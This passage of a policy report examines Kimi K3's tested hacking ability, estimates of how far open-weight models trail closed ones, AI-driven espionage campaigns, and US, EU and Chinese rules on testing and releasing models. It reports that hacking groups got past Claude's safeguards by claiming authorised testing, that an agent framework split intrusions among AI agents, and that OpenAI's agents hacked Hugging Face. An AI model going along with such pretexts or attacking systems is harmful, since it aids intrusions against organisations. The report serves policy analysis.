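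K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai and previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reports. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, so its whole score came from partial progress. The best closed models achieved code execution on an average of 20 flaws. Because the sample is small, K3's true rate of code execution on similar flaws could be as high as about 7%.

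The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

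UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulation used in the test, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path through it that its designers deliberately left.

A success rate of one in ten can still be useful to an attacker, who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). At $85 each, roughly what UK AISI calculated for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, they would cost less than $1,900. In practice, attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss, which lowers that chance, and failures on a live network might alert the victim.

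K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. For the comparison with closed models, the evaluators had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers of those models face filters that K3's users do not. For a criminal who can't defeat the filters, the practical gap between K3 and the best closed models is therefore smaller than the gap in their scores.

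CAISI estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. Its estimates for all the other models used more tasks and covered more kinds of hacking, so K3's estimate is less certain. The evaluators published nothing on whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon.

### How evaluators turn scores into months

Evaluators often express the performance gap between open and closed models as a lag. They find the closed model that an open one matches and count the time between the two releases. If an open model from June performs like a closed one from February, the lag is four months.

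UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to hacking. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

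CAISI uses a statistical model borrowed from school testing, in which AI models are the students and benchmark tasks are the exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* depends on the gap between the model's ability, θᵢ, and the task's difficulty, δⱼ:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI fits these values to all the results at once and converts abilities to a scale on which 400 more points mean ten times better odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, so on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI compared V4 Pro with the trend for leading American models and put it about eight months behind.

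The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Edwards and Emberson (2026) used the index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

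| Open model | Evaluator | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, as CAISI interprets its figures | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks; simulated networks | 4 months; just under 7 |
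| GLM-5.2 | CAISI (2026) | Cyber; all fields | 4 months; 6 |
| Best available each day | Edwards and Emberson | ECI | 4 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far behind V4 Pro is range from two to eight months, and much of the difference comes from who chose the tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Private tests are more trustworthy because developers can tune a model to public ones, deliberately or not. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas a developer can leave out those on which its model did badly.

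Evaluators also disagree about what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson treat an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of their resampled results. If they required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag would grow from four months to six. For example, Moonshot's earlier K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months before. K2.6 therefore fails the stricter test, but the scores are close enough that it might pass the looser one.

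CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, but some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

All these lags probably look too short, because closed developers sometimes keep their best models private for months and Epoch can't score a model that has too few public results. Luck can make the lags look too long. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often scored above its true ability by chance. If evaluators test more closed models than open ones, a closed model's lucky result is more likely to set the date from which they measure the lag.

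UK AISI's lag figure measures only how long open developers took to match the hacking ability that closed models had in February. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever measured, and UK AISI warns that its result does not predict when an open model will repeat them. Defenders who plan around a window of four to seven months could have more or less time than that.

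UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate how many months K3 lagged behind the frontier. Others, judging it by its general abilities, thought it was very close. AI researcher Nathan Lambert, writing on Interconnects, put the gap at perhaps three to five months and noted that K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the accepted estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

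These judgements are compatible with the government tests, because a model can be near the top in general ability and well behind in writing exploits. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. So a regulator who wants to know whether an open model has made a dangerous ability freely available has to test for that ability, rather than rely on an aggregate of benchmarks as the AI Diffusion Rule did.

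### What attackers did with DeepSeek

Attackers were already getting results with DeepSeek's models, the best of which had done worse than GLM-5.2 in UK AISI's tests. On 29 October the security company CrowdStrike described a spying campaign by a group with links to China in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The group used ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. The group ran it mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

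One ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. It gave the news site CyberScoop a figure of about 140 compromised organisations, which includes intrusions it inferred with moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

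The software saved the attackers a great deal of labour. A CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that a human typically enters up to 40 commands an hour and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the list prices that CAISI quotes for V4 Pro, that much input would cost between about $20 and $2,400, depending on how much of it DeepSeek's servers had already stored. (CrowdStrike's published findings do not identify the version of DeepSeek, so this is only a rough guide.)

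The methods were mostly familiar. Against a Greek government body, for instance, the operator gave the agents a file from 2022 containing login keys that nobody seemed to have changed. A model can exploit such carelessness without discovering new flaws in Chrome. The campaign succeeded without abilities of that kind, so K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution is only limited reassurance.

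It is much less clear that open weights made the campaign possible. The attackers may have run DeepSeek on their own machines or paid for DeepSeek's hosted service, and the published accounts do not establish which. If they used the hosted service, DeepSeek could have cut them off, and publishing the weights did not help them. They could also have used another model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests the framework can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

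Hackers also use closed models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that four groups relied largely on versions of Claude, and less on DeepSeek, when they attacked targets including Argentine health care organisations between May and August. They often got past the safeguards by claiming the work was authorised security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a campaign against about thirty organisations.

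Anthropic detected that campaign because it ran the model. Nobody can monitor someone running downloaded weights in the same way. CrowdStrike learned as much as it did about Vapor Panda partly because the controller intermittently exposed the attackers' files, and it could study the other four groups because they left their servers open. This evidence leaves out careful attackers, so the known cases probably undercount misuse of open models and can't show what share of attacks involve them.

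The reports also cannot show how many of the attacks would have happened anyway. In Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), researchers say that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing work to AI. AI may explain the increase, but the groups may also have grown or received new orders in the same period. For the Vapor Panda campaign, Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike nor the press report it relied on cites confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so the larger numbers call for some caution.

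ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October because of the misuse, but copies continue to circulate.

### What Washington can do about a foreign release

American licence rules do not bind a Chinese company that publishes a model in China, so the US government has to restrict either the company's suppliers or the Americans who want to use the model.

A company on Commerce's Entity List generally cannot receive goods and technology subject to the EAR unless the supplier has a licence. Commerce added Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, in January 2025. Seventeen months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Listing a company may slow its work on new models by making chips harder to buy, but it does not stop Americans from downloading models it has already released.

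Treasury sanctions would go further by forbidding American people and companies to do business with Moonshot, including paying it for hosted access. It is unclear whether sanctions would cover a free download, partly because informational materials are exempt. The US government could also make Hugging Face, an American company, remove the files, though Chinese sites could still offer them.

Commerce can also prohibit technology from foreign adversaries when it poses an undue risk to Americans. In 2024 it used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, banning sales and then updates. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but K3 needs nothing further from Moonshot. A similar ban would therefore depend on finding and punishing the people who ran it. Large companies would probably comply, but a small firm running the model on rented chips would be hard to detect.

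A procurement ban is easier to enforce because the government controls its own computers and contracts. Several federal agencies and states barred DeepSeek's app from official devices in early 2025. Such bans protect government data without affecting what private users do.

The mildest response is a public warning. In 2025 CAISI reported that security weaknesses and censorship in DeepSeek's models might put developers, consumers and national security at risk, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Warnings help companies choose a model, but they work best if foreign readers trust the evaluator. Commerce Secretary Lutnick made that trust harder to earn by presenting the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The K3 assessment had the advantage of a British co-author and a public benchmark that others could run.

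By late 2026 Washington had used warnings, bans on official devices and export restrictions on particular companies. It appears not to have prohibited private use of Chinese weights.

### The argument over a ban

OpenAI had asked for stronger action well before K3. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it called DeepSeek state-controlled and proposed that the United States and its close allies ban Chinese-made models that created privacy and security risks, partly because Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over users' data. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's hosted service, but running the weights on a disconnected computer sends no data to China. Users of the weights still face the risks of hidden flaws and weak safeguards, which are harder to check.

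Anthropic's submission that month focused on tighter chip controls and on government capacity to test both foreign and domestic models. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. K3 received roughly the kind of testing Anthropic wanted, but the episode showed the limit of such testing, because Moonshot published the weights four days after the evaluators found that K3 could attack a weakly defended network. In July 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark drew attention to the shrinking cyber gap in his newsletter (*Import AI 465*), under the line "The cyber-eschaton cometh".

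Both companies compete with free Chinese models. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued that the heads of American labs would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw a serious competitor. This commercial interest does not make the security concern false. UK AISI, which sells no models, takes a similar view of the danger and describes the open release of highly cyber-capable models as a persistent and irreversible risk.

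A ban would hurt small companies most. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not follow if Washington tightens its restrictions, because the cost would fall on firms that cannot afford the largest American laboratories' fees. It cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The firm invests in start-ups, and its figure excludes those that use only closed models, so it overstates how much of the sector a ban would affect. The start-ups that do depend on Chinese models would be hurt immediately.

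Such a ban would improve security only slightly. Vapor Panda's operators would have ignored an American ban, while the organisations they attacked would have lost a cheap tool for finding their own weaknesses. The case for keeping Chinese models out of military systems and power grids is stronger, because a hidden flaw there could do great damage and the people who run them can afford an alternative.

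## Testing before release: the US voluntary programme and the EU AI Act

American and British evaluators could test Kimi K3 but had no authority over the Chinese company that made it. The US government has more influence over domestic developers, and on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting them to let the government test their most capable models before release. Under its AI Act, the European Union requires developers to test such models themselves and can fine those that don't. According to press reports, the American programme exempts open models altogether. The EU relaxes some duties for open models, except the most powerful ones.

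### What the June order provides

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers models based on their cyber capabilities. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model has crossed that threshold. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the programme.

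A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Because the 30 days come before a limited release, the public might wait longer. That could give hospitals, banks and utilities time to use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers can. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft Trump declined to sign in May had allowed 90 days, and that one early draft would have made the review mandatory.

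The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines. It states that its testing provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models, including for their "publication". It does not specify what happens if a model tests badly. Officials could ask the developer to delay release or add safeguards, but the order gives them no power to require either.

Trump's AI cybersecurity order leaves other laws untouched, and ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. An analysis on Mondaq (2026) points out that Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and worked with it to reduce the risks, so cooperating did not protect the company. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form",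 which seems right for closed models. An open developer has less to fear after release, because export controls very probably don't apply to published weights.

### A framework that stayed secret

On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

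Public knowledge of the US framework comes mostly from people who spoke anonymously to reporters. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, is the fullest account. Ramkumar's sources said the framework asks for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, as measured by benchmarks. That phrase is loose enough that a developer and the White House could disagree about whether a model qualifies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. Industry executives said bypassing the review would be risky, especially if somebody later found a safety problem.

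Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do well on published questions, or to do badly on purpose. That reason doesn't apply to the programme's scope, its deadlines or the way officials choose trusted partners. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Small companies can't plan for a threshold they have never seen, while the largest laboratories can ask the officials who briefed them.

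Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that independent research centres with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time, which is a drawback when the review lasts at most 30 days.

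CAISI, the evaluator that tested Kimi K3, has only an indirect role in the order, through its parent agency NIST. It has since been struggling. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. (The administration now prefers the term "super intelligence", and has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

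### Which open models the exemption covers

On 4 August, White House officials discussed the framework with staff from leading AI companies in a closed meeting. The companies learned there that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the programme, according to people cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. It remained unclear whether American open-weight models would also be exempt.

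Other reports indicate that open models are exempt. Ramkumar's sources said the guidelines exempt open models made by American companies. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* cites two sources for a general exemption and gives Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples of open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds that the exclusion holds "at least for now".

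The exemption therefore almost certainly covers open models from both countries. Some of the outlets may have spoken to the same people, and outsiders cannot check their accounts against the framework. But the reports agree on the main point, and none describes an open model that the government plans to test.

Even if an open model is exempt from this programme, the government can still test it on its own initiative, as CAISI did with K3 in July. But the public may not see the results. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports.

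### The dispute over open models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, and The Straits Times describes the exemption as a setback for him. CNN reports that he says he does not oppose open weights but doubts that they make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". His company sells closed models and would benefit if cheaper open rivals faced the same reviews, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but does not refute it. A hostile user can do at least as much with published weights as with hosted access, so a government that worries about the hosted version of a model has reason to worry about the open one.

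Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants a "flexible" framework in which government and industry share information. He said formal regulation would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" going through the process. His worry about speed has some basis. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. But Cairncross's objection applies mainly to rules that fix the tests in advance. Congress could require developers to submit their models and let evaluators change the tests, much as the June order lets the NSA maintain its own benchmark.

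The best evidence for the industry's case is the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. CNN reports that Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open-weight model to investigate and defend itself because closed models' guardrails hindered the work. Nvidia then announced an alliance to promote open security tools, arguing that defenders need systems they can study and adapt. OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting open weights from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but did not join the alliance.

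Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who runs models, so it too has money at stake. The Hugging Face case shows that open models can help defenders when closed models refuse. This is a good argument against banning open models but a weak one against testing them, since developers can still release a model's weights after a 30-day evaluation.

### Does the exemption defeat the purpose?

The exemption for Chinese models mostly reflects Washington's limited influence over their developers. A Beijing company is unlikely to give an American intelligence agency early access to its model, and a voluntary programme can't require it to.

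This defence doesn't work for American models, because nobody has to enforce anything if the company agrees. Meta and Nvidia both sent staff to the August meeting, and either could give the government a set of weights as easily as OpenAI could.

Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not match the best American closed models, and UK AISI had put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. A better defence of the exemption is therefore that open models were not yet dangerous enough to need testing. But the threshold already leaves out weaker models, whether open or closed, so the exemption affects only open models that cross it, and these are the ones for which testing before release matters most.

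How soon this happens depends partly on how the NSA sets its threshold. If it fixed the threshold at the level the best closed models reached in April 2026, and open models stayed six months behind, open models would begin to cross it in October. If the NSA instead raised the threshold whenever the frontier moved, as the phrase "state-of-the-art" suggests, open models would never cross it while they trailed, however dangerous they became. A moving threshold makes some sense as a measure of marginal risk, since it identifies abilities nobody has had before. But it would miss the moment when everyone gained access to an ability that a few companies had kept behind filters.

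Testing an open model before release could warn defenders, even though the order gives officials no way to stop the release. If the government learned 30 days ahead that an open model could break a common kind of software, it could tell the software's maker and get some of the flaws fixed. The exemption for American open models removes that chance and avoids only a short delay. It looks more like a choice to help American open developers compete with Chinese ones, which Cairncross has said the administration wants to do, than an acceptance of limits.

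### More promises, and perhaps some duties

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, which both publish model weights, signed a one-page accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor models in training and deployment for risks that include biological and chemical threats, which the June order does not cover. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they later agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Monitoring during training could catch a dangerous ability before a company releases the weights, but monitoring in deployment does little once other people run the model on their own machines.

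Some in Washington want firmer rules. In August five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" that made Chinese alternatives look more predictable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a significant say. Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's AI task force, is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force has until about 1 February 2027 to make recommendations.

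### What the EU asks of open models

The AI Act already imposes duties of this kind. Since 2 August 2025 it has required the provider of a new general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
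- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of models that qualify as open-source are exempt from the duties to document the model and to inform companies that build on it. Providers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. They all still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because published weights reveal very little about that data.

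Many open-weight models may not qualify. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that allow only research or that restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so Llama would probably not qualify.

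The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale across the EU. The reasoning is that openness can partly replace paperwork, since outsiders can examine the model themselves, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safe. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is particularly valuable for open models because compliance may be harder to secure after they are released.

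The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as a systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable.

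OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after these duties began to apply. The larger model took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the estimate given earlier, so its training compute would not trigger the presumption. The threshold is easy to apply before any testing, but a more efficient developer can build a capable model without reaching it.

### Evaluations and the Commission's powers

Under the EU AI Act, a provider whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not require government testing or permission before release.

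A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to report their findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still show that it meets its legal duties in some other way.

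The code treats security much as the Diffusion Rule did, in that a strong open release reduces what developers of closed models must do. A signatory can stop protecting a model's weights once it has published them, and it does not have to apply the code's security measures to a closed model weaker than one that anybody can download.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

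The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerns other parts of the Act, such as the deadlines for AI used in hiring and other high-risk settings. As proposed, it did not change the 10²⁵ presumption or the treatment of open models.

### One open model under both systems

Suppose an American company trains an invented model called Rowan and plans to publish it under a fully open licence. Rowan has 400 billion parameters, all of which it uses for every token, and the company trains it on 20 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token:

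6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Rowan is therefore at almost five times the EU threshold. The table is based on the assumptions that the company also offers Rowan in the EU and that the reports about the US framework are accurate.

| Stage | US voluntary programme | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No notice required | The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that Rowan will pass 10²⁵ |
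| Testing | Exempt, even if Rowan is excellent at hacking | The company must evaluate Rowan, test it adversarially and reduce the risks |
| Release | The company can publish at once | The company can publish without approval if it has met its duties |
| After release | The programme gives officials no remedy | The Commission can investigate, fine the company and tell it to withdraw Rowan |

Now suppose Rowan can break into well-defended company networks. If the American company doesn't look for this ability, or finds it and keeps quiet, the US government may learn of it only after publication. In the EU, the company has to look for it, and the risk of a fine gives it a reason to act on what it finds. If its annual turnover were €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million.

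The European system still depends heavily on the company's own tests. If the company underestimates Rowan's risks and publishes it, the Commission can get the official download removed but can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The duty to report incidents is also less useful for an open model, because the company can't see what most users do with it.

Modified versions are another weakness. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who adapts a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original's training computation, which for Rowan would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Rowan's developer would therefore need to test what an attacker could do with modest retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

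If Rowan's developer were Chinese, it would have the same EU duties and would also need a representative in the EU. But a company with no European business might ignore a fine, and the weights would remain online elsewhere. The EU's mandatory rule works best on companies that want to sell in Europe, including most of the large American developers. The US government has chosen not to test those developers' open models.

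## China's draft export controls and their treatment of open release

The Chinese government can stop a Beijing company from publishing a model, whereas the United States and the European Union can do little to prevent it. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes export controls on the country's most advanced AI models, including their weights. The announcement's draft list of controlled technologies has no legal force yet, but its requirement to register exports took effect the same day.

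The draft would add 40 technologies to a catalogue that China has revised periodically since 2001. AI accounts for 23 of them, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Companies could not export the prohibited technologies and would need a licence for the restricted ones. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six bans and 17 restrictions among the AI entries. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have finalised the list since then. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a consultation draft on 3 December.

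Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any technology on the draft list. The duty also covers exports already under way. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the triggers: transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, letting a foreign entity take control of it, or anything else the Commerce Ministry specifies. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a duty, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

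### Three tests for large models

A company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology if the model met any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

Core technology includes the finished weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, the model's architecture, and methods for training the model efficiently or running it faster. A developer that kept its weights in China but sent its training code to a partner in Singapore would still need a licence.

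Training data can bring in a smaller model. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", which the cyberspace regulator broadly defines as information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that there are exceptions for important data that anyone can legally obtain, and for models in which it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if they also meet several safety conditions. (Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives the impression that a model must both use important data and pass one of the size or ranking tests. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat these as separate grounds.)

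The computing test would catch no Chinese model at present. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese developers are short of chips, and many use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 71 billion at a time, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). At six operations per active parameter per token, Alibaba would have to train it on about 235 trillion tokens to reach the threshold:

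10²⁶ / (6 × 7.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.35 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

The parameter test fits Chinese models better. In October ChinaTalk counted four that met it: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so a developer that wanted to avoid the rule could stop at 1.9 trillion. A large model would also still need a licence after smaller models overtook it, until officials raised the threshold. The Commerce Ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, and it may have to do so often, because Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

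The ranking test is the broadest and least predictable. A model could qualify on overall performance, skill in a special field, usage, safety or training efficiency. The draft does not name a ranking body, and leaderboards often disagree. A cheap model of middling ability might need a licence because it is popular, and an unusually safe model might need one for its safety alone, even though the rule is meant to improve security. Developers could try to avoid the test by staying off leaderboards, or by waiting until newer rivals pushed their model out of the top ten.

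The ranking test also gives developers a reason to publish a model's weights on the day it launches, before outsiders can evaluate it. A model that nobody outside the company has used has no public ranking, so it might avoid the test. Moonshot instead offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for 11 days before publishing the weights, which gave leaderboards time to rank it and the British and American evaluators time to evaluate it. The incentive to skip this period is weak if licences for open release are automatic, as the ministry has promised.

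### Bans and licences for offensive cyber tools

The draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and automatically alters it to escape detection. The ban would apply only above set performance thresholds, and only to technology capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A separate entry would ban the export of high-performance AI agents used in those settings. AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities would need a licence if they met certain benchmarks. This lighter treatment makes sense because defenders also need to find flaws in their own software.

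It is unclear whether the ban on malicious code covers general models. Kimi K3 tried to write exploits and attack a simulated network when evaluators asked it to, but Moonshot built it as a general assistant. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest officials may consider whether a system is designed specifically or mainly for a sensitive use. On that reading, the ban would cover a program such as ARTEX, which the hackers in the Vapor Panda campaign used to direct their AI agents, but not the DeepSeek model they ran it on.

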